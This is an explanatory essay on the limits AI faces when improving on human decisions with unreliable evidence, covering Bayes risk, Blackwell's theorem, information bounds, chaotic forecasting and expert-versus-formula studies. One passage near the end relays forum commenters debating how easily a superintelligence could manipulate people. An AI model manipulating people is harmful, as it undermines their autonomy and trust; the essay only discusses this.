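# How far AI can improve on human decisions when its information is unreliable

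## What it means to improve on a human decision

People make most of their important decisions on imperfect information. A doctor treats a patient based on a scan that may mislead, a judge grants bail after reading a police file, and a lender relies on income figures the borrower supplied. AI systems now advise on such decisions and sometimes make them, often using the same information. How much they can improve on a person depends on why the person goes wrong. If a doctor misreads a clear scan, a better reasoner could avoid the mistake. But if the scan is misleading, a doctor can read it correctly and still make the wrong treatment decision, as would a better reasoner with only that scan. Statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to measure these two kinds of failure separately.

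### The parts of a decision problem

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, list what a decision problem must contain before anyone can call a decision good or bad. It needs a *state*, the unknown fact the right choice depends on, and *evidence*, everything the decision-maker can observe about the case. It also needs a set of possible *actions* and a *loss*, a number for how bad each action is in each state (Hullman and colleagues instead use a score to maximise). Finally, it needs a probability distribution, which specifies how common each state is and how closely the evidence tracks it.

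The running example is a traveller deciding whether to book a flight that may be late. Booking earns $0.50 if the flight is on time and costs $1 if it is late. Declining costs $0.50 if the flight would have been on time and earns $0.80 if it would have been late. If *p* is the probability of a delay, booking is worth 0.5 − 1.5*p* on average and declining is worth −0.5 + 1.3*p*, so booking is better only when *p* is below about 36%. A traveller who puts the chance of delay at 40% should therefore decline, even though the flight will probably be on time. A person can go wrong either in estimating the chance of delay or in choosing what to do given that estimate.

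Hullman and colleagues judge a decision by the evidence available when the person made it, not by how things turned out. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain has decided well even if the day stays dry. Such luck evens out over many cases, so average loss can still distinguish good decision-makers from bad ones.

### Bayes risk and processing error

For each piece of evidence that might turn up, some action has the lowest expected loss. The *Bayes risk* is the expected loss of a decision-maker who takes that action every time:

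Bayes risk = average over all evidence *x* of (the smallest expected loss of any action, given *x*)

Nobody with the same evidence and background knowledge can do better on average than by choosing the action with the lowest expected loss. The average loss from always choosing that action is the Bayes risk. Any average loss above the Bayes risk is *processing error*, the extra loss from using the evidence badly.

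Suppose a patient is equally likely to have an infection or not, and the only evidence is a laboratory report that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the patient is infected. Treating a healthy patient and missing a sick one are equally bad. The probability of infection is 80% after a positive report and 20% after a negative one, so the best policy is to treat only after a positive report. This policy is wrong 20% of the time, which is the Bayes risk.

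Now take a person who usually follows the report but does the opposite one time in ten. In the nine cases out of ten where this person follows the report, the error rate is 20%; in the tenth it is 80%. Overall:

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26

The person is wrong in 26% of cases. An AI that reasoned perfectly from the same report would lower the error rate by 6 percentage points, to 20%. Reducing it further would require better evidence.

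Those 6 points can arise in two ways. If the person's reversals are random lapses, caused by fatigue or inattention, they are *random error*, and combining several people's decisions reduces them. If three such people read the same report, lapse independently and take a majority vote, the vote goes against the report only when at least two of them lapse at once. That happens 2.8% of the time, and the error rate falls to 21.7%. If the person instead distrusts every report from one laboratory, which handles a tenth of the cases and is as reliable as the rest, the error rate is again 26%, but this is *systematic error*. The same person will give the same wrong answer tomorrow, and if colleagues share the distrust, a vote among them changes nothing. Voting doesn't remove the report's own mistakes either. They may be random from patient to patient, but everyone who reads a mistaken report reads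 the same mistake.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, made a similar split using real data from four years of probability forecasts about geopolitical events. Their model separates systematic bias, random noise and partial information, meaning relevant facts that a forecaster lacks. Simple averaging of many forecasts improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Partial information is similar to the Bayes risk, except that another forecaster may know the missing fact. More elaborate ways of combining forecasts, such as prediction markets, recovered some of this missing information.

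Processing error can also arise at different stages. A person may start with the wrong idea of how common each state is, misread the evidence, revise beliefs by the wrong amount, or hold the right belief and still choose the wrong action. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) re-analysed an experiment in which people read charts and decided whether to hire a new player. Their decisions were nearly optimal given the information they had drawn from the charts, but the probabilities they reported were well short of optimal. The amount of processing error measured in an experiment can therefore depend on the form of answer people are asked to give.

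How flawed human decisions appear can also depend on what experimenters did not tell participants. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions made with predictions on display. Only 10 had at least one condition that gave participants enough information to work out the best decision. In the other 29, some of what looks like bad reasoning may be due to missing information, since even a perfect reasoner would have had to guess.

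AI systems have processing error of their own. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave language models artificial problems whose best answers were known exactly. They asked each model for a probability and, in a separate prompt, for an action, and then divided the loss above the optimum in two:

total regret = belief loss + optimization residual

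Belief loss is the extra expected loss from acting on the model's stated probability instead of the true one. The residual is the gap between the action the model gave and the best action for its stated probability. It can be negative, when the action is better than the stated probability warrants. On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning effort had no regret. With reasoning switched off, it did much worse. Even when given the probability, it chose the best action only 87% to 90% of the time, an error rate close to that of the imaginary person above. As the number of features in each case rose to five, models that had been perfect on the easy problems began to incur losses from inaccurate beliefs. An AI does not start out at the Bayes risk, so any real comparison with a person has to weigh the processing error of both.

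### Where unreliable information enters

So far the decision-maker has known that the report is right 80% of the time. An AI has to learn this, typically from past cases that each carry a *label*, the answer that someone attached to the case. Unreliable information can therefore enter both through the evidence about the current patient and through the data the AI used to learn how reliable such evidence is.

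Errors at the second point can do damage even when the evidence in the present case is unchanged. Suppose that one label in six in the training records is wrong, at random and with no connection to the report's mistakes. Reports will then agree with labels only 70% of the time:

0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.70

An AI that assumes the labels are correct will underestimate the report's accuracy. This does no harm in the example where both errors are equally bad, because the best policy is to follow the report whether it is 70% or 80% accurate. But if a missed infection is three times as bad as a needless treatment, treatment is worthwhile whenever the probability of infection exceeds 25%. After a negative report the true probability is 20%, so the patient should not be treated, but the AI estimates 30% and therefore treats everyone. If a needless treatment counts as one unit of loss, the average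 loss per patient rises from 0.4 to 0.5, even though the laboratory's reports are as accurate as before.

Whether that extra loss reflects poor reasoning by the AI depends on its background knowledge. Hullman and colleagues allow for this by defining two standards, one for an agent who knows the true distribution and one for an agent who knows only an approximation of it from a sample of labelled cases. An AI with no sign that its labels are faulty could meet the second standard and fail the first. A learner's prior assumptions matter too. Sun and colleagues supplied labelled examples whose frequencies matched the true probabilities exactly, but the models showed belief loss on the harder problems. Part of this loss disappeared when the researchers recalculated the "true" answers under a different rule that fitted the same examples, which suggests that the models were applying a reasonable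 rule other than the intended one.

Information also differs in who chose the observations. *Inherited information* is data, records and reports that others chose, produced or filtered before the AI received them. *Self-gathered information* is what the AI observes by choosing its own questions, tests or actions. Either kind can be used in training or as evidence about a particular case. A patient's existing file is inherited evidence, and a further blood test that the AI orders is self-gathered. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023), the economist Tom Cunningham contrasts a program that learns to predict people's recorded answers with one that learns backgammon, chess or Go by playing against itself. The first program learns from inherited information, while the second learns from the results of its own games, which don't depend on human opinion.

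### Which human is the benchmark

The Bayes risk is a fixed standard once the evidence and background knowledge are fixed, but "better than a human" is less precise. Cunningham gives it four meanings, which he calls weak, medium, strong and super-strong. In the table below, *a* is the correct answer, *hᵢ* is the answer of person *i* out of *m* people, and E stands for the average over questions. The AI passes a comparison if its average squared error is no larger than the quantity shown.

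The last two columns show the comparisons for the laboratory report when both kinds of error are equally bad. Group A consists of three people who each act against the report one time in ten, independently. In group B, one of the three always follows it. For yes-or-no answers, the squared error is the error rate, and a majority vote replaces the averaged answer.

| Comparison | Quantity to beat | Group A | Group B |
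|---|---|---|---|
| Average person's error (weak) | (1/*m*) Σ E[(*a* − *hᵢ*)²] | 26.0% | 24.0% |
| Error of the averaged answer (medium) | E[(*a* − (1/*m*) Σ *hᵢ*)²] | 21.7% | 20.6% |
| Best single person (strong) | minᵢ E[(*a* − *hᵢ*)²] | 26.0% | 20.0% |
| Best person on each question (super-strong) | E[minᵢ (*a* − *hᵢ*)²] | 14.7% | 16.2% |

An AI that is wrong 21% of the time beats the average person, the majority vote and the best individual in group A, but beats only the average person in group B. The two groups differ by just one person. The majority vote beats the best individual in group A but loses to the best individual in group B, which is why Cunningham says that the two cannot be ranked in general.

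The super-strong figures are below 20%, the lowest error rate anyone can reach with this report, because the comparison picks the winner on each question after the truth is known. When the report is wrong, a person who lapsed on that patient gets credit for a correct answer. No hospital could use this as a method, since nobody can tell beforehand whose lapse will give the right answer. Even a perfect reasoner fails the test. The standard makes more sense when people differ in knowledge, so that the geologist is right about rocks and the lawyer about contracts.

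Results on a set of visual puzzles called ARC show how much it matters whether an AI is compared with the average person or the best one. In *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), about ten people attempted each puzzle. On the harder of the two public sets, the average success rate after three attempts was 64.2%, while at least one person solved 98.8% of the puzzles. A program that solved 80% would be well above the average person and well below the best person on each question. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on a hidden set of such puzzles, and 88% with far more computation. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes this as "surpassing the nominal human baseline". But *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98% alone and 100% between them. The puzzle sets differ, so the figures are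 not exactly comparable, but the claim plainly relied on a comparison with roughly average people. For the successor test, *ARC-AGI-2* reports that people solved 66% of the items they attempted and that at least two people solved every puzzle, partly because the designers had dropped puzzles that fewer than two people could solve.

Whether AI improves on human forecasts depends on which people it is compared with. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. In autumn 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that leading models had overtaken the median forecast of the general public but still trailed superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, with a score of 0.101 against 0.081. By July 2026,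 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, though the human forecasts dated from 2024 and the comparison relied on extrapolation.

The superforecaster figure is a median over many people, so this was the medium comparison. It was a hard one because pooling had already removed much of the individual noise. The strong comparison came in September 2026, when AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One tournament is a small sample, and luck affects who finishes first.

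A live market is harder to beat than a panel of people who each answer once, because traders see one another's prices and keep revising. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the averaged forecasts of a group of language models had roughly twice the Brier score of such a market (lower is better), even after allowing for the market's later information. These models were not the specialised systems that did well in the Metaculus Cup, so the results do not conflict, but they do show that "a human crowd" can mean quite different things.

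All of these comparisons depend on who was in the pool. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, complain that the human scores in AI research often come from whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the AI. That seems reasonable for a general scale of ability. A hospital considering a diagnostic system instead needs to compare it with the doctors who would otherwise make the diagnosis, working with the time and records they normally have.

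## The limit set by the evidence

Even a perfect reasoner can't do better on average than the Bayes risk, and a short argument shows why.

### Why no reasoner can beat the Bayes risk

A reasoner amounts to a rule that turns evidence into an action. The rule may be extremely complicated, and it may include an element of chance, but the state can influence the action only through the evidence. Take all the cases in which the evidence is *x*. The reasoner's expected loss on them is a weighted average over the actions it might choose:

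expected loss given *x* = Σ over actions *a* of Pr(*a* | *x*) × (expected loss of *a*, given *x*)

For any evidence *x*, a rule that chooses among actions at random has an expected loss equal to a weighted average of the actions' expected losses. That average can't be lower than the smallest of them, so no rule does better than always taking the action with the smallest expected loss given *x*. Averaging these smallest losses over all *x* gives the Bayes risk, which is the lowest expected loss any rule can achieve with this evidence. Greater intelligence can produce a better rule, but it doesn't make the laboratory's results more accurate.

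A reasoner's error rate can fall below the Bayes risk by luck over ten patients, but not over thousands. If someone calculates a Bayes risk of 20% and a system keeps making errors in only 10% of cases, the calculation probably left out some of the evidence. The system may also be using the patient's age, for example, or the time the doctor ordered the test.

### Degraded copies of the evidence

Decision-makers often receive their evidence second-hand. Suppose a clerk summarises the laboratory report and, one time in ten, writes down the opposite result by mistake. The summary is right if the report and the clerk are both right, or if both are wrong:

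0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Someone who sees only the summary can do no better than follow it, and will be wrong 26% of the time. The earlier person who went against the report one time in ten had the same error rate, but a better reasoner with the same report could have reduced it by 6 points. Here the reversals are already in the summary, so they add to the Bayes risk of everyone who sees only the summary. An AI can remove those 6 points of error only by obtaining the original report.

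The statistician David Blackwell turned this observation into a general theorem. He used the word *experiment* for any source of evidence whose results depend on the state with known probabilities. One experiment is a *garbling* of another if adding noise to the second reproduces the first, where the noise depends on the result and not on the state. As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the theorem, three conditions on experiments *P* and *Q* are equivalent:

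- *Q* is a garbling of *P*.
- Every decision strategy that is possible with *Q* is also possible with *P*.
- Every decision-maker who reasons correctly does at least as well with *P* as with *Q*, whatever the loss function and whatever the starting beliefs about the state.

The third condition follows easily from the first. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, writes each experiment as a table of probabilities, with a row for each state and a column for each result. If *M* is the table of noise (here, the clerk's one-in-ten reversals), then *Q* = *PM*. Suppose *D* is a decision rule for the summary. A person with the original report can add the clerk's noise to it with a ten-sided die and then apply *D*. Because (*PM*)*D* = *P*(*MD*), each action has the same probability in each state as it had with the summary, so the expected losses are the same. The person with the original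 therefore never has to do worse, and would normally do better by skipping the die.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved in general that garbling an experiment never makes it more useful for any decision. The converse is harder to prove. It says that if one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision, the second must be a garbled version of the first. Blackwell proved this only for problems with two states. Sherman and Stein extended the result to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction.

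In many pairs of experiments, neither is a garbling of the other, and then neither is better for every purpose. Suppose test A detects every infection but gives a positive result for 40% of healthy patients, while test B never gives a false positive but misses 40% of infections. Half the patients are infected, as before. The table shows the lowest average loss per patient achievable with each source, counting the less serious error as one unit.

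| Evidence | Both errors equally bad | Missed infection three times as bad | Needless treatment three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory report | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Clerk's summary | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Test A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Test B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The summary is necessarily worse than the report in every column. Whether test A or test B is better depends on which error matters more, so a hospital can't choose between them without deciding how bad each error is.

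The theorem doesn't cover every summary a person might write. A nurse who has seen the patient may correct details that look wrong when summarizing a report, so her changes depend partly on the patient's true condition. Her summary can then contain information that the report lacks, and an AI would do best with both documents.

### Measuring the limit in bits

Blackwell's theorem compares sources of evidence without putting a number on how much either one contains. Information theory supplies the number. It measures uncertainty about the state by *entropy*, in bits. With 1,024 equally likely possibilities the entropy is 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no questions, each halving the field, would identify the right one. The *mutual information* between the state *S* and the evidence *X* is the average amount by which seeing the evidence reduces the entropy:

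I(*S*; *X*) = H(*S*) − H(*S* | *X*)

The *data processing inequality* limits what anyone can do with that information afterwards. If *Y* comes from *X* without any further contact with the state, then

I(*S*; *Y*) ≤ I(*S*; *X*)

This follows from the easy half of Blackwell's theorem. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* notes that a more informative experiment lowers expected uncertainty at least as much as a less informative one, under every concave measure of uncertainty, including entropy. The laboratory report contains about 0.28 bits of information about the infection, and the clerk's summary only 0.17. If *Y* were instead an AI's written analysis based on the report alone, it couldn't contain more than about 0.28 bits about whether this patient is infected, however long and sophisticated it was.

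A source that provides more bits can still be less useful, though. Tests A and B each provide about 0.40 bits, more than the report, but test B leads to a higher loss than the report does when a missed infection is three times as bad as a needless treatment.

*Fano's inequality* converts bits into a minimum error rate. For *N* equally likely states:

error rate ≥ 1 − (I(*S*; *X*) + 1) / log₂ *N*

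Suppose a machine has failed and there are 1,024 equally likely causes, which amounts to 10 bits of uncertainty. The engineer's evidence removes 4 bits on average, leaving 6. The engineer then guesses the cause. Learning whether the guess is right provides at most 1 bit of information, and if it is wrong, identifying the true cause takes at most 10 more. The 6 remaining bits therefore can't exceed 1 + 10 × (error rate), so the error rate is at least 50%. An error rate of 10% would require at least 8 bits of evidence.

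Actual error rates can be much higher than this minimum. If the 4 bits leave 64 equally likely causes, the engineer's guess is wrong 98% of the time. A sensor that identifies the cause exactly in 40% of failures and gives no information in the rest also provides 4 bits, but the guess is then wrong only about 60% of the time.

### What reading and computation can add

All these limits depend on background knowledge as well as on the evidence in the file. Suppose that a tenth of patients take a drug that reverses the laboratory's result, and that the report is wrong for one in nine of the others. Overall it is still wrong 20% of the time:

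0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.20

The patient's file lists the drug, but the doctor has never heard of the effect and follows every report. An AI that has read about it can take those patients' reports to mean the opposite, which lowers its error rate to 10%. The doctor and the AI have the same file, but the AI faces a lower Bayes risk because it knows what the drug's listing implies.

People also differ in how much they can infer from the same evidence. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* retells a case from the psychologist Gary Klein, about a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was strangely quiet and hotter than a small fire could explain. The lieutenant ordered everyone out, and the floor then collapsed into a burning basement that he hadn't known was there. A novice would have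 noticed the same heat and quiet, but only someone who knew how kitchen fires normally behave could recognise them as signs of something wrong. Compared with a specialist, AI systems that have learned from much of the written record may have this kind of advantage in many fields at once, at least where someone has written the relevant knowledge down.

Computation, by contrast, adds no information about the state. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so anyone who has the number has all the information needed to find them. The same is true of a number hundreds of digits long, but nobody has published a practical way to find its factors with ordinary computers. The Bayes risk of naming them is zero, yet everyone's actual error rate is close to 100%. All of that loss is processing error, which more computation or a better algorithm could in principle remove. For example,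 in tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.5 eliminated its losses on the simplest problems by reasoning before it answered, with no change in the evidence.

How much an AI could gain by thinking harder therefore varies widely between tasks. With the laboratory report, a few seconds of arithmetic is enough to learn everything the evidence can show. In mathematics or chess, a statement or position can contain all the information needed to find the answer, but working it out can still take years.

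### How much can anyone infer from a little data?

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that people greatly underestimate how much a powerful mind could infer from very little evidence. In his story, a world of unusually intelligent people receives a slow message from outside their universe and works out much of the senders' physics from it. The people stand for an AI that thinks much faster than its makers. Yudkowsky also claimed that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis, though perhaps not its leading one, by the third frame.

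In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), the blogger titotal replied that such a reasoner would have no grounds to favour general relativity, because much simpler rules fit the frames equally well.

Some arithmetic supports titotal's point. Three positions at equal time intervals are enough to calculate one acceleration, in pixels per frame squared, but checking whether the acceleration is constant takes a fourth. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity's corrections to Newton's theory are smaller than one part in a billion. If the apple falls through 1,000 pixels, the two theories' predictions of its position differ by less than a millionth of a pixel. A webcam records whole pixels, a garbling that removes this difference. Each frame may hold millions of bits, but almost none of them bear on which theory is right. Watching the video should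 therefore not change how much the reasoner favours one theory over the other.

A weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim about the apple holds. A reasoner that starts with a list of every possible law of physics can consider general relativity before it sees a single frame, but it needs evidence to pick that law out from the rest. Physicists got that evidence from the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight, where the predictions of general relativity and Newton's theory differ by amounts that instruments can detect. An AI trained on physics textbooks learns the results of those observations from the text and doesn't have to infer them from a video.

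Sotala concludes that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence, even though unpredictability limits what intelligence can achieve. Some writers argue that past a certain point extra intelligence brings little benefit, because looking further ahead means considering exponentially more possibilities and, for many kinds of prediction, making exponentially more measurements. Sotala accepts that these limits are real but points out that people aren't necessarily close to them. That seems right, but how close people are has to be measured field by field, and in forecasts of human affairs there may be little room for improvement.

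### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Weather is the standard example of a system where better reasoning runs into a limit quickly. It is *chaotic*, which means that small differences between two starting states grow exponentially. If an error in measuring the present state grows in proportion to *e*^(λ*t*), where λ is the growth rate and *t* is time, a forecast remains useful until the error reaches the largest size that its user can tolerate. That moment is the prediction horizon:

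*T* = (1/λ) ln(tolerated error / initial error)

Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring the atmosphere 1,024 times more precisely halves the initial error ten times. Each halving adds two days, so the forecast stays useful for 20 days longer. Adding another 20 days would take a further 1,024-fold improvement, or about a million-fold in all.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use this reasoning to argue that some abilities have low ceilings. No amount of intelligence can predict a chaotic system in detail for long, because instruments have finite precision, models are imperfect, and quantum effects add uncertainty. An AI could still learn the system's statistics, such as how often storms occur in a region, although Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems even the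 statistics change unpredictably. They write that detailed weather simulations become useless after about ten days.

Ten days is probably too pessimistic, but meteorologists commonly put the limit for a single detailed forecast at about two weeks. The horizon formula may also overestimate how far ahead forecasts can reach, because it assumes that tiny errors grow at the same rate as large ones. In meteorologists' usual account, errors at small spatial scales grow faster. If the first halving of the initial error added two days to the forecast, the next one day, the next half a day and so on, then endless improvements in measurement would never add more than four days.

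Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit. They ran GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, from 732 starting times in 2020 for which they already knew the later weather. They compared each forecast with what happened, adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments cut the average error at ten days by 86% and improved all 732 forecasts. For 61 of the cases, they fitted the starting states to 32 days of later weather, and the forecasts remained useful by a standard measure for 27.5 days.

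Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because finding each starting state required knowing the weather that followed. Most of each correction was specific to its day. When Vonich and Hakim added the average correction to every starting state, the error fell by only 1–2%. A starting state that leads to a good month-long forecast may exist with no way to find it in advance.

The adjustments probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults as well as for errors in the measurement of the atmosphere. Removing measurement errors should help any good weather model, but the same starting states reduced the error at four days by 62% in GraphCast and by only 21% in a second model, Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which explains some of the gap.

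Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, studied this with 36 new cases. This time they left the starting states unchanged and adjusted a small part of GraphCast to fit each known outcome. The ten-day error fell by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting states. A good fit to past weather therefore can't show how much of the original error came from the measurements and how much from the model.

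Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both models. Under this rule, the new starting states reduced the error by 31% in GraphCast and 21% in Pangu-Weather. These are more believable estimates of what better measurements could achieve, although an error common to both models could still affect them. Fitting a separate correction to the model for each day of the forecast reduced the error by 87%, but with so much freedom the procedure may have fitted the peculiarities of each case. They acknowledge that this "raises uncertainty" about their earlier reading of the 30-day result as evidence that the atmosphere is predictable for longer than meteorologists had thought.

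### Acting without a long forecast

Commenters on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* at the forum LessWrong mostly accepted that chaos limits prediction, but disputed how much this would restrict a very capable AI. One pointed out that an AI could be far above human level without being omniscient. For example, an AI that could imitate ten trillion clever, conscientious people working together at a hundred times human speed still could not forecast next month's weather.

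Another objection was that intelligence is mostly about getting results, and that people cope with weather largely by preparing for whatever comes. The Bayes risk is a limit for a given set of actions, and a new action can lower it without new evidence. Suppose the hospital with the 80% report obtains a mild drug that cures the infection. Its side effects count as a loss of 0.1 for each patient, sick or healthy, while a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1. Giving the drug to everyone halves the expected loss, from 0.2 to 0.1, even though the doctors are no better at telling who is infected. The data processing inequality doesn't prevent an AI from improving on the human decision by inventing such a drug.

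Frequent measurement also reduces the need for long forecasts. If errors double every two days and a controller measures the system every two days, its error never exceeds twice that of a single measurement. A small push at the right moment can have large effects in a chaotic system, so a controller that knows the current state well may need very little force to steer it. But as one commenter noted, this works only while the controller stays in contact with the system, and whether the extra measurements are worthwhile depends on the decision.

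The same condition applies to Heninger and Johnson's suggestion that unpredictability might make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. One commenter doubted this, arguing that people are easy to manipulate and that many ordinary people are already very good at manipulating others. Another replied that chaos might still offer some protection. If an AI had to keep adjusting its influence as a person's thoughts drifted, a stay in the countryside without a phone might be enough to end that influence.

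## Using the same evidence better than people do

Since the 1950s, psychologists have measured processing error by giving an expert and a formula the same evidence and comparing how well they predict. If a simple sum of test scores predicts better than a psychologist who has the same scores, the psychologist's processing error is at least as large as the difference between their prediction errors, even if the formula's own error is far above the Bayes risk.

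### Formulas against experts

The American psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 comparisons of experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). They covered questions such as which patients would recover and which prisoners would break parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

In 2000, William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 studies of human health and behaviour in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%, with little difference in the rest. The average gain was modest, and often a formula's only advantage was its lower cost. In most of the studies where experts did better, they had information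 that the formula lacked, so we can't tell whether they reasoned better or just had better evidence.

Lewis Goldberg showed in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) that formulas fitted to psychologists' judgements were usually more accurate than the psychologists themselves. In his data, 29 clinical psychologists had used 11 scores from a personality test to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to reproduce that person's judgements as closely as possible, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

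Robyn Dawes took this further in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979). He tried formulas that gave every predictor the same weight, and formulas with random weights that only had to make each predictor count in the right direction. The table shows the correlation between predictions and outcomes in three of his examples, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The last column shows formulas whose weights came from past outcomes, tested on new cases.

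| Prediction | Human judge | Copy of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even random weights beat the judges in all three examples. Equal weights beat fitted weights in the two student examples because each had only about 100 students, too few to estimate the weights reliably. Fitting was worthwhile in the third example, which had 861 patients. People still contributed something important in choosing which predictors to measure and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

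### The lens model

A copy can beat the original because people don't apply their own rules consistently. The *lens model*, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, separates this inconsistency from other sources of error. It treats a judge as someone who sees the outcome only through a set of cues, such as test scores, and it fits two weighted sums of those cues, one to the outcomes and one to the judge's predictions. The judge's accuracy *r*, the correlation between predictions and outcomes, is then

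*r* = *G* × *Rₑ* × *Rₛ* + *C* × √(1 − *Rₑ*²) × √(1 − *Rₛ*²)

- *Rₑ* is predictability, the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that best predicts them.
- *Rₛ* is consistency, the correlation between the judge's predictions and the weighted sum that best reproduces them.
- *G* is correct weighting, the correlation between the two weighted sums.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge picks up something relevant that a weighted sum misses.

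Take a judge with predictability 0.7, consistency 0.7 and correct weighting 0.9, and suppose for now that *C* is zero. The judge's accuracy is

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.44

A formula that copies the judge's weights has a consistency of 1, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The best weighted sum also has the correct weights, so its accuracy is 0.70. The judge's predictions explain 19% of the variation in outcomes (the square of the correlation), the copy's explain 40% and the best weighted sum's explain 49%. Most of the improvement comes from applying the judge's own rule every time. An AI trained only to imitate this judge could make that gain without data on outcomes, but it would need that data to correct the weights.

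With these numbers, each 0.1 increase in *C* adds about 0.05 to the judge's accuracy, and the judge matches the copy when *C* reaches 0.37. A judge who uses cues in a valid but complicated way, for example by treating a high score as alarming only in young patients, will appear inconsistent when modelled as a weighted sum. Replacing the judge with that sum would lose that skill. An AI that can learn complicated rules has less of this problem, provided its data include the relevant facts.

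### Bias, information and noise

Applying the lens model requires knowing which cues the judge used. These are easy to identify in a laboratory but hard to identify when someone predicts a war after weeks of reading the news. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, developed a model that needs only the forecasts and the outcomes. It separates bias, information and noise, the same split they later applied to methods of combining forecasts.

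They explain it with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters state the probability of two heads. With no other information, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. These answers vary with the outcome, so the variation counts as *information*. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and has seen neither toss, will say 36% every time, which is *bias*. A forecaster who hears the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first toss will also alternate between 50% and 0%, but this variation has nothing to do with the outcome, so it is *noise*.

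For real events, the model assumes that an event happens when the sum of all relevant influences, *Z\**, is above zero. A forecaster arrives at an impression *Z* of that sum and turns it into a probability. The three components are:

bias = E[*Z*] − E[*Z\**]

information = Cov(*Z*, *Z\**)

noise = Var(*Z*) − Cov(*Z*, *Z\**)

where E is an average, Var measures how much a quantity varies, and Cov measures how far two quantities vary together.

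Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues applied the model to a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers forecast events such as Serbia becoming a candidate for European Union membership. The organisers gave some people about an hour of training in probability, put some in teams whose members could debate each other's forecasts, and at the end of each year grouped the top 2% together as superforecasters. The table compares forecasts made 30 days before each question closed. The last three columns give the model's estimate of how much each component contributed to the improvement, as a percentage of the starting Brier score.

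| Comparison | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained to trained individuals | 0.21 to 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained individuals to trained teams | 0.19 to 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams to superforecasters | 0.14 to 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

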